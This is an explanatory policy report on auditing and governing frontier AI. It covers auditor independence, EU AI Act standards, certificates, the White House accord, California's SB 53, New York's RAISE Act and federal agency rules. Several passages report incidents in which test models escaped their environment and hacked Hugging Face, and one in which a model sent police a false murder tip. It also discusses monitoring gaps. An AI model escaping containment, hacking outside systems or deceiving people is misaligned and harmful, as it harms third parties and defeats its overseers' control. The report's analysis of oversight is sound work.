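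Many of the people best qualified to audit a frontier AI company used to work for one and still own shares. The proposal bans lead auditors from holding shares directly in the company they audit and requires everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. If a long waiting period would exclude too many experts, recent employees could do narrow technical tasks under someone else's direction. This is a sensible compromise, but the lead auditor may still depend on the former employee's judgement.

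Brundage and colleagues also want a body that audits the auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after the Enron scandal. An AI version would be a nonprofit that sets standards, inspects completed audits and withdraws accreditation from bad auditors. A government would give final approval to its standards. To check an audit, the nonprofit could give a second team the same access and see whether it reaches the same conclusion. Many of its board members would come from outside both the AI and auditing industries. The accounting board's inspectors still regularly find careless audits, so a similar body for AI would probably reduce careless auditing without eliminating it.

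### Cost, leaks and false reassurance

Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. A company that spends billions on computing can easily afford this, but a start-up may not, so requiring audits could protect the largest firms from competition. To address this, they propose auditing only companies near the frontier and demanding more assurance where the risk is greater. If audits stay voluntary, though, careless companies can skip the expense and gain an advantage over careful rivals. They therefore recommend that governments require audits when buying AI for uses such as health and defence.

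Money can't immediately produce more auditors. In January 2026, probably only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, which few organisations could supply. A lead auditor could hire specialists from other organisations, and universities could train researchers to help. Funding is also growing. METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that access needs to come with expertise and repeatable tests.

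Every auditor with access to secrets is another target for thieves. In 2026, attackers stole one of METR's keys for using public models and later probed its public-facing systems, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Keeping the evidence on the audited company's equipment reduces this risk but gives the company more power over the auditors, since it can take back the laptops they use.

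False reassurance is harder to prevent. Many people assume that a financial audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but auditors promise much less. The label "independently audited" could mislead the public in the same way if the auditor spent three weeks on one model and took most of the company's statements on trust. Clearly stating the assurance level and exclusions in the report would help, provided the company also includes them in its press release.

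Gyges makes a more basic objection, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR's criticism in May shows that an assessor without legal powers can still contradict a company in public. But METR can't make Anthropic stop training a model, and Anthropic can end METR's access.

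## How do legal requirements become standards and certificates?

METR can examine Anthropic's models only while Anthropic allows it. The EU's AI Act will give providers less choice, because they will have to show that a high-risk system meets the law before they sell it. But the Act is often too general to check a system against. For example, it requires the head-CT tool to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The EU relies on private standards bodies to supply the detail. The first of their standards for the Act took legal effect in October 2026, more than three years after the European Commission asked for them.

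### From a request to a legal presumption

Since 1985, EU product laws have set out essential requirements and left the technical details to standards. A standard for the AI Act normally goes through five steps:

1. **Request.** The Commission asks for standards and lists the legal requirements they should cover. It sent its AI request in May 2023 to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, and revised it in June 2025.
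2. **Drafting.** A joint committee called JTC 21 writes the text. Its experts apply through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend meetings and explain the law, but they don't write the standards.
3. **Public enquiry.** The national bodies publish the draft, collect comments and vote.
4. **Approval.** The committee revises the draft, the national bodies vote again, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
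5. **Citation.** The Commission checks whether the standard reflects the law. If it does, the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

Under Article 40 of the Act, a provider that follows a cited standard gets a presumption of conformity, meaning it is legally assumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission explains in its FAQ on AI standards that this shifts the burden of proof to the authorities. Suppose an inspector doubts that the head-CT company manages quality properly. The inspector has to show where the company falls short of the law if it followed a cited standard, but the company has to show that its system is good enough if it designed its own.

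The Commission asked for standards on ten subjects: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. By October 2026, it had not requested any for general-purpose AI models, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that European Parliament Research keeps up to date. Providers of those models can follow a code of practice, but it gives them no presumption of conformity.

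### EN 18286, the first cited standard

EN 18286 covers quality management, meaning the policies, procedures and responsibilities a provider uses to make sure it follows the law. The public enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. CEN's catalogue entry for the standard, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), records a formal vote that closed on 11 June. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, records that CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July and that the Commission cited it on 14 October.

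The standard covers Article 17, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The October 2025 draft has clauses on staff competence, design, testing, data, suppliers, system changes, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. It defines quality as compliance with all the duties the Act places on providers.

EN 18286 does not supply the technical detail for Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the AI system itself. ANEC, a European consumer organisation that helped draft the standard, points out in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) that it addresses risk management, human oversight, data quality and cybersecurity. But each of these subjects has its own standard in preparation, and the 2025 draft of EN 18286 has an annex on how the standards fit together. EN 18286 is also written for providers, so it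 doesn't cover how a deployer such as a hospital should meet its duties under Article 26.

A checker could use EN 18286 to ask the head-CT company how it decides whether version 4.3 is ready for release, who is responsible, and whether staff followed the procedure last time. The limit on how many bleeds version 4.3 may miss would have to come from somewhere else.

The company probably already has a quality management system, because medical device makers commonly follow another standard, ISO 13485. The 2025 draft of EN 18286 lets the company add the new requirements to that system instead of running two.

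### Where the other standards stand

In February 2026, VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026), a guide from a German technology association, placed human oversight in Part 1 of the EN 18229 series, together with logging and transparency. The committee has since divided the series into five parts, and CEN's draft on human oversight is now Part 3. Some catalogues are out of date. One German entry for Part 2 still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", above a description of CEN's new draft on transparency.

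| Subject | Standard or draft | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Commission cited it on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | German enquiry ended on 11 November 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry ended on 27 July 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | German draft edition dated January 2027 |
| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | German enquiry ended on 7 October 2026 |
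| Accuracy | EN 18229-4 (planned) | Project began on 4 August 2026 |
| Robustness | EN 18229-5 (planned) | Project began on 4 August 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | German enquiry ended on 15 July 2026 |

The letters "pr" mark a draft. The German dates come from entries by DIN, Germany's standards body, including *AI Risk Management* (2026) and, for cybersecurity, *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Enquiry dates can differ between countries. Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, also lists drafts on bias, datasets and conformity assessment.

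EN 18286, the quality management standard, took 349 days from the start of its enquiry to its citation. At the same pace, a draft would have to enter its enquiry by about 18 December 2026 for the Commission to cite it by 2 December 2027, when the first high-risk duties apply. The human-oversight draft, which DIN published on 7 August 2026, would be cited in late July 2027, leaving providers about four months to apply it. The transparency draft would be cited at about the deadline, and the accuracy and robustness projects will probably be late. These are rough estimates from a single case, and technical standards may well take longer.

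### Why the EU postponed the duties

CEN and CENELEC missed their original deadline of April 2025 and then an extended one of August 2025. The duties for Annex III uses, such as hiring software, were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but no cited standard existed by then. EU lawmakers changed the dates through an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties would have applied, as Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes.

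The amendment postponed the Annex III duties by 16 months, to December 2027, and the duties for AI in regulated products by a year, to August 2028. The recitals of *Regulation 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) attribute the postponement to the late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities and arrangements for conformity assessment.

Providers can now wait to see more of the standards before they finish their systems, but people such as job applicants must wait 16 months longer for the protection. The new dates are fixed, so if a standard is late again, the duties will apply without it and each provider will have to work out for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means.

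Article 41 allows the European Commission to write its own "common specifications" where standards are missing or inadequate. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said it had no plans to do so at that stage. It said it might issue guidance to fill the gaps, and would reconsider common specifications if the finished standards fell short.

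### The dispute over faster drafting

In October 2025, to speed up the work, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in it to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The wider working groups would then receive each draft "for information and final comments". If a draft did well in its public enquiry, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without a formal vote. Two weeks earlier, the boards had frozen new projects unrelated to the Commission's request, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025).

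The law firm CMS reported that several committee members warned the plan could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences. CEN and CENELEC replied in their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* that the measures were exceptional and temporary, and that every draft would still go through an enquiry open to all national members and stakeholders.

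The reply is weaker than it looks, because when CEN and CENELEC skip the vote, they will address comments from the enquiry only in the standard's next version. Suppose a doctors' association points out that the human-oversight draft lets a provider test an override once and call it reliable. CEN and CENELEC could publish the draft with that fault and correct it later. If the Commission cited the faulty version, providers would get a presumption of conformity after a single test. The Commission could refuse to cite it, but it would be under pressure to accept it because the standard is already late.

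EN 18286 apparently took the normal route, since CEN's catalogue records a formal vote. The boards wanted the key standards ready by the end of 2026, but in October the other standards the Commission had requested were still under development.

### Should private bodies settle questions of rights?

A harmonised standard on bias or human oversight affects people's rights, and the experts who write it don't answer to voters. Corporate Europe Observatory, which investigates corporate lobbying, took this objection to the Ombudsman and said a few large companies dominated the drafting. The EU's Court of Justice had treated harmonised standards as part of EU law in 2016, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in giving people access to them. The group argued from these judgments that the drafting should be open too. It wanted the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and meeting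 minutes, make consultants disclose their clients, and ensure a better balance of interests.

The Commission replied that a draft has no legal effect until it is cited, and that the 2024 judgment therefore doesn't apply to drafts or minutes. It added that it didn't hold the experts' affiliations and that disclosing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. Seven Commission officials follow the committee's work. Once a standard is cited, the European Parliament and member states can formally object to it.

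The Commission's legal distinction is clear, but it provides openness at the least useful stage, after a standard has been cited. By then, an objection has to overturn a rule that providers already follow, whereas comments can change a draft fairly easily. DIN also charges at least €428.40 for three of the drafts: €105.20 for human oversight, €173.40 for risk management and €149.80 for cybersecurity.

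The Commission has a better case on the balance of interests. It cited a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the committee's experts. A small-business organisation leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The Commission also argued that technical standards need industry expertise and that companies are their main users. But a headcount doesn't measure influence. A large company can pay someone to attend every meeting, while the trade union confederation receives about €366,000 a year from the EU for all its standards work, not just AI. Outsiders also can't easily check the questionnaire's results, which are on a platform that requires a login.

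Standards can also leave some questions of rights open. The draft of EN 18286 requires providers to address risks to fundamental rights, but its annex on consulting the people affected is only guidance. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, insists that standards remain technical tools and do not regulate workers' rights or working conditions. That will be difficult for human oversight, which depends on working conditions such as how many cases each reviewer has to check and whether reviewers can overrule the system without being punished.

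The Commission's checklist for reviewing standards creates a related problem. It calls for reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices, which would help any auditor. But it also calls for requirements that concern the product's design and properties, not the competence or resources of a company. A standard that closely followed the checklist could require an override button and a test for it, but could hardly require a hospital to employ enough radiologists to use the button.

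On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the European Commission to make the development of EU standards for AI more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### When a provider may assess itself

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, the procedure that shows it meets the legal requirements. Article 43 sets out who does the checking:

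- **Most Annex III uses.** For uses such as hiring and credit scoring, the provider assesses itself. It checks its quality management system against Article 17, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it developed the system as documented. It then signs a declaration and adds the CE mark.
- **Biometric systems in Annex III.** The provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications that cover the requirements for the system. Otherwise it needs a notified body.
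- **Regulated products.** The provider follows the procedure in the product's own law. For the head-CT tool, a notified body for medical devices also examines the AI requirements.

A CE mark on hiring software will therefore mean only that the provider has declared its own product compliant. Authorities can inspect the software later, but nobody outside the company has to check it before it starts ranking applicants. Clear standards matter most here, because without them the provider both interprets the law and decides whether it has complied.

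For biometric systems, the standards will reduce the need for outside scrutiny. If the duties applied today, providers would need a notified body, because EN 18286 alone doesn't cover the requirements for the system itself. Once the Commission has cited standards for all those requirements, a provider that follows them can choose not to use a notified body.

### Three certificates and what they attest

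Buyers often can't wait for EU standards, so they ask for existing certificates, commonly ISO/IEC 42001, SOC 2 and AIUC-1. None of them gives a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, and each examines something different.

ISO/IEC 42001 is a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An auditor checks whether the organisation has policies, assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and corrects problems. Certificates usually last three years, with a lighter audit each year. A separate 2025 standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for the bodies that issue the certificates.

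The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001 for Article 17 but rejected it because its purpose and its understanding of risk differ from the AI Act's. In management standards, risk usually means any uncertainty that affects the organisation's objectives, which for the head-CT company could include losing a large customer, whereas in the Act it means the likelihood and severity of harm, such as a missed bleed. The two approaches overlap, because organisations following ISO/IEC 42001 are also expected to consider how their systems affect people. The draft of EN 18286 includes a table matching its clauses to those of ISO/IEC 42001, which should help certified companies reuse much of their work.

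SOC 2, from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), is strictly speaking a report with an accountant's opinion rather than a certificate. It covers an organisation's control measures for security and, optionally, for availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of these measures on one date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months. To test a measure, the accountant might take 25 employees who left during the year and check whether the company closed their accounts on time. Such tests give good evidence about who can access patients' scans, but they don't show whether the AI reads the scans correctly.

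AIUC-1 is a newer certificate for AI agents from AIUC, which also works on insurance for agents. It includes quarterly technical tests of the agent. In 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint offering that pairs the certificate with a SOC 2 examination (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*).

| Certificate | What the assessor examines | What a buyer still doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The organisation's system for managing AI | Whether a particular product works well |
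| SOC 2 | The organisation's control measures, on one date or over a period | Whether the AI's outputs are right |
| AIUC-1 | AI agents, including technical tests each quarter | How the agent behaves after an update, until the next test |

Quarterly tests suit products that change quickly. If a fault appears at a random time, the next quarterly test will be an average of about six and a half weeks away, compared with 26 weeks for a yearly test. But a company that updates its agent every two weeks will still release about six versions between quarterly tests, so most versions will reach customers without going through one.

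Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in assessments being demanding. But she rightly warns that customers may mistake a narrow assessment for an endorsement of the whole product. A hospital offered a certified agent for its worklist should therefore ask which version the assessor tested, what other software the agent was connected to, and what the assessor left out.

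## What have AI companies and public agencies adopted?

AI companies and public agencies have signed many safety commitments and written many policies, but outsiders can see far fewer test results. Signing a commitment is quicker than writing procedures to carry it out, and evidence that the procedures work comes only from using them and recording what happens. The imaginary hospital had a clear override procedure, yet its locums couldn't move a flagged scan down the worklist.

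### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for SpaceX's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon, which also develop large models, did not sign.

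The two-page accord commits each company to "four layers of controls and audits". Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reproduces much of the wording:

1. The company monitors "the capabilities and alignment" of its models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also ensures that they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
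2. It empowers an internal team to check that these safeguards are "operating as intended" and that someone fixes any problems.
3. It brings in an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess the same thing.
4. An "independent committee of the board of directors" receives reports from all of these people and oversees the repairs.

The accord set no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. Stan lists them. The last column below adds evidence that would show a commitment had an effect.

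| Date | Commitment | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | A fault the team found, and the date the company fixed it |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | A report that states its scope and any failures |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safeguards | Working safeguards by the dates in the roadmap |
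| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those safeguards | A test result below the minimum, and what the company did next |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | A decision that the committee changed |

The board meeting is the weakest commitment of the five, because the companies only "will aim to have" it by the end of January, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The standards are internal, so each company can choose its own minimum.

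### What the accord leaves open

The accord calls for independent assessment without specifying who is qualified to do it, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai points out that two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. The four commitments also don't prevent a firm from helping to design a company's safeguards and then assessing them. Brundage and colleagues' proposals on fees, shareholdings and waiting periods would supply much of the missing detail if the companies adopted them.

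The phrase "operating as intended" is also a problem because the company decides what it intends. Suppose a company's monitoring software reliably checks one in every hundred sessions in which the company's agents use the internet. An auditor could truthfully report that the software operates as intended, even though 99% of the sessions go unchecked. Like NIST's framework, the accord needs another source to set the standard for passing.

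The companies have a deadline for hiring an auditor but none for finishing an audit. A company that signs a contract on 31 December will have 31 days before its board committee is due to meet. Even an audit at the lowest assurance level in *Frontier AI Auditing* takes a few weeks to a few months, so some committees will probably review compliance before the auditor has reported. Under the four commitments, the auditor's findings go to the board and don't have to be published.

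The accord also doesn't specify what happens to a company that breaks it. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, which may include breaking a public promise. But when Trump named the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he listed the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA, not the commission.

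The task force could still supply some of what is missing. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that its four leaders warned companies in October that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate repairs. One of them, the defence undersecretary Emil Michael, is to build a system for companies to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to settle how the government should handle AI. That period ends on about 12 February 2027, less than two weeks after the companies' last deadline. At its first meeting, the task force planned a report on AI risk but didn't discuss new laws or rules.

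### Why a voluntary agreement might be worth having

Congress has not agreed on a federal law. According to Duball, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that consensus was hard to reach and that technological progress had made an earlier congressional task force's proposals obsolete. The companies signed a voluntary agreement in one meeting, and they can revise their safeguards without waiting for a vote. They also know more about their models than any regulator does. Trump made a similar argument, telling reporters that the models were very complex and hard for outsiders to get into.

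A joint commitment can also ease competitive pressure. A company that delays a model for safety testing may lose customers to one that doesn't, so each has a reason to prefer that they all slow down together. Huang described the companies as "moving together as one", and Zuckerberg called the accord a start. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

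Critics doubt that companies will police themselves when it costs them money. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that reducing the risks would take legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers. Duball also cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff raised security concerns months before the company's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to the report, these concerns went unheeded while executives pressed for faster testing. An internal safety team would have helped only if it had the power to delay the tests.

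Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, published methods, disclosure of conflicts of interest and outside quality review. Her company sells such assessments, but the accord's text supports her criticism. Her commercial interest is a greater concern when judging her remedy, because accreditation rules modelled on the existing assurance profession would suit firms like hers better than a small research nonprofit.

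The accord has no penalty for breaking it, but companies can still be held liable under other laws. Plaintiffs in a class action over the Hugging Face hack accuse OpenAI of violating California's computer fraud law. A court could order OpenAI to pay damages whether or not it kept its promises to the White House.

### California holds companies to their own rules

California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

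The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these companies to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. The framework describes how the company uses recognised standards, what thresholds it sets for dangerous capabilities, and how it reduces catastrophic risks. With each new frontier model, the company publishes a report that summarises its risk assessments and how much outside evaluators were involved. The company also sends the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

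SB 53 lets a company choose its own thresholds and safeguards but requires it to comply with them once they are published, and the attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design suitable practices while giving public bodies the power to verify the companies' claims. The law doesn't require a third-party audit, so breaches have to be detected some other way.

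In September 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, accused OpenAI of violating California's AI safety law at least three times (Nolan and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework in which it promised to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The reports on its next three major releases, from the GPT-5.6 preview in June to GPT-6 Astra in September, contained no tiers.

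OpenAI replied that it was confident it complied. It had assessed the models under an older policy, its Preparedness Framework, and said the newer document explains how its practices match particular legal requirements. Under that older policy it rated Astra's cyber capabilities "critical", the highest level, so it did test the models for safety. But according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control, the risk that OpenAI's own incidents had just made prominent.

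The accusation is unproven, but it shows that outsiders can check a specific promise, because anyone can search a report for the four tiers. If the company had promised only to "assess risks as appropriate", the Midas Project would have had nothing to look for. SB 53 therefore gives companies some incentive to make vague promises, unless the state requires detail. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in these frameworks among the choices California has to make early.

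The penalty is up to $1 million per violation. OpenAI would owe at most $3 million if a court counted each of the three releases as one violation, or $12 million if it counted every missing tier. Either fine would be small for a company of OpenAI's size, but an official finding that it broke a safety law might do it more harm.

### The hack that nobody had to report

SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents soon afterwards. OpenAI made the Hugging Face hack public, although California concluded that it didn't meet the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

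The gap comes from how the law defines a critical incident. Most of the events that count involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The law calls a risk catastrophic only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer can also count, but only if the deception happens outside an evaluation and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A break-in during a test that hurts no one can therefore fall outside the definition.

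OpenAI opposed SB 53 but later asked California to strengthen it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wants the law to cover models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI would define these incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. This definition would cover the Hugging Face hack, but probably not the false murder tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police, because the model filled in a public form and took nothing.

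A lower threshold would bring in more reports that someone has to read. Singer and colleagues want California to make sure it hears about serious incidents, and they list how to sort incident reports as an early decision for the state. A sensible rule might require a short notice for any unauthorised access to an outside system and a full investigation only for serious cases.

### New York's RAISE Act and the EU code

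New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). She had objected that the original would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments made the act much more similar to SB 53.

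A company can now write one framework and one report per model for both California and New York, because the two states' laws have identical requirements for these documents, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York's law differs mainly in enforcement. It gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's usual 15 days, and it creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee the law. The department can write detailed rules, which could specify how detailed a framework has to be.

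The faster deadline applies only to qualifying incidents, and the two states define catastrophic risk the same way. New York's office may also accept federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The system Michael is building for the White House could eventually serve as that standard, but only if the federal government puts its requirements in writing.

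Illinois has passed a similar law. John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Bailey wrote the report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that usually favours light regulation. In December 2025, Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI laws, but an order cannot repeal them, and Congress has so far failed to override them.

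The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, is a third approach. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties for these models bind every provider, and the code offers a way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers that breach the Act's duties for these models, on the same scale as for most of its other duties.

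Under the safety chapter, a company sends the Commission's AI Office its full framework and, before putting each of its most capable models on the market, a report on that model. The public may see only summaries, and only where these help people assess or reduce the risks. Independent outside evaluators must test the model unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe, or the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The code also requires companies to report serious cybersecurity breaches within five days, even if nobody is hurt.

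OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the same four risks that companies are expected to assess under the EU's voluntary code. OpenAI probably wrote the document with both the EU code and California law in mind. If so, a promise it made to satisfy the voluntary code became enforceable in California.

| Framework | What the public sees | What the government receives | Who checks | Status in December 2026 |
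|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | A roadmap for safeguards | Incident warnings, once the system exists | Internal team, hired auditor, board committee | Voluntary, no penalty |
| SB 53 | Safety framework; a report on each new model | Critical incidents; summaries of risks from internal use | Attorney general; no required audit | In force |
| RAISE Act | The same documents | Incidents within 72 hours | A new state office and the attorney general | In force from 1 January 2027 |
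| EU code | Summaries, where needed | Full framework, model reports, serious incidents | Outside evaluators in many cases; the EU's AI Office | Voluntary, but the duties behind it are enforceable |

A small nonprofit was able to spot a missing assessment because California's documents are public. The EU's AI Office sees much more, including details that would be dangerous to publish, but outsiders have to trust it to act on them. A legislator could combine the two approaches by requiring a public list of every assessment a company has promised and the date it completed each one, while the details stay with the regulator.

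### OpenAI's safety cases

Some companies have gone beyond what any American law requires. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced safety cases alongside the company's reviews before internal use and public release.

The review before internal use fills a gap in companies' safety checks, which often concentrate on public release. The models that hacked Hugging Face and the one that gained internet access in September had not been released. Checking a model this early also lets the company reject it fairly easily, because no customer is waiting for it.

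So far, what outsiders know about OpenAI's process comes mostly from OpenAI. The Nimrod aircraft also had a safety case, but the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe. To find out whether OpenAI's safety cases are better, an auditor would have to read the unredacted versions and look for one that failed, or for a model that staff received late because a reviewer wasn't convinced. If every case passed at the first attempt, the auditor would have reason to examine the reviewers. The auditor that OpenAI has promised to hire by the end of December could begin with these checks.

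### Federal agencies and high-impact AI

US federal agencies have stricter written rules than the AI companies do. In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which directs how agencies operate, issued a memorandum known as M-25-21. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material or similarly significant effect on people's rights or safety. For such a system, an agency must:

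- test it before use and write an impact assessment
- monitor it afterwards
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight and a way to intervene
- offer the people affected a way to appeal
- consult users and the public.

The memorandum gave agencies a year, until April 2026, to put these practices in place, and required them to stop using any high-impact system that fell short. The Biden administration had earlier set a deadline of 1 December 2024 for a similar list, with extensions of up to a year for agencies that weren't ready. The replacement deadline was 16 months later, so an agency that had missed the first one was no longer late, even if it had done nothing to comply.

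An agency can also waive a requirement for a particular system. Its chief AI officer must find in writing that following the rule would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer reports the waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency publishes a summary. These conditions are reasonable, but the officer works for the agency that wants the waiver, usually has the job of promoting AI there, and tells OMB only after granting it.

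The agencies' public inventories of AI uses are the best place to compare the rules with practice. The Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory listed Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app that immigration officers use, as high-impact and deployed. Immigration and Customs Enforcement had been using the app since May 2025, but according to the inventory, it was still developing ways to monitor the app and had not finished the impact assessment.

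The department published the inventory in January 2026, a little over two months before the deadline, so the entry doesn't prove a breach of the memorandum. But officers had been scanning people's faces for eight months without the assessment that was supposed to come before deployment. Outsiders can see this only because the form has a separate question for each practice. The department would have answered yes to a single question about whether it manages the system's risks.

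The inventories have a serious limit because agencies fill them in themselves. An agency can report that it tested a system without attaching the results, and it can leave a tool out of the high-impact category if it decides the tool isn't a principal basis for decisions. New York employers used much the same argument to avoid audits under Local Law 144. An inspector general or the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, could sample entries and ask for the test reports.

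### Two audits of New York's own AI

New York's State Comptroller has audited how state and city agencies govern AI. The Comptroller's February 2023 audit of New York City, *Artificial Intelligence Governance*, examined the police, the schools, the buildings department and the children's services agency. It concluded that the city had no effective framework for governing AI. Agencies had to report some of their AI tools each year, but no common rules covered how the tools were used, so each agency had developed its own approach.

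Police department officials, for example, told the auditors that they used only facial recognition technology that NIST had evaluated. But they had not reviewed NIST's results for their own software or decided what level of accuracy they would accept. NIST's evaluations measure and compare algorithms but don't certify any of them as good enough for police work.

Two years later, the Comptroller published a similar audit of the state government, *New York State Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). The state's technology office had issued an AI policy in January 2024 that required human oversight and attention to fairness. The auditors visited four agencies, responsible for prisons, motor vehicles, transport and services for older people. They found that the policy left each agency to work out what responsible use meant, with too little guidance and training. None of the four had specific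 procedures for testing whether its AI was accurate or biased.

The two audits describe different stages of adoption. The city lacked common rules in 2023, while the state had rules in 2025 but its agencies couldn't show that they had followed them as far as testing. The state would have passed a survey that checked only for an AI policy. The Comptroller chose just eight agencies, and not at random, so the results can't be generalized to every department. They do suggest asking an agency for its most recent test result before asking for its policy.

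## How do AI frameworks compare with the rules for medical devices, banks and weapons?

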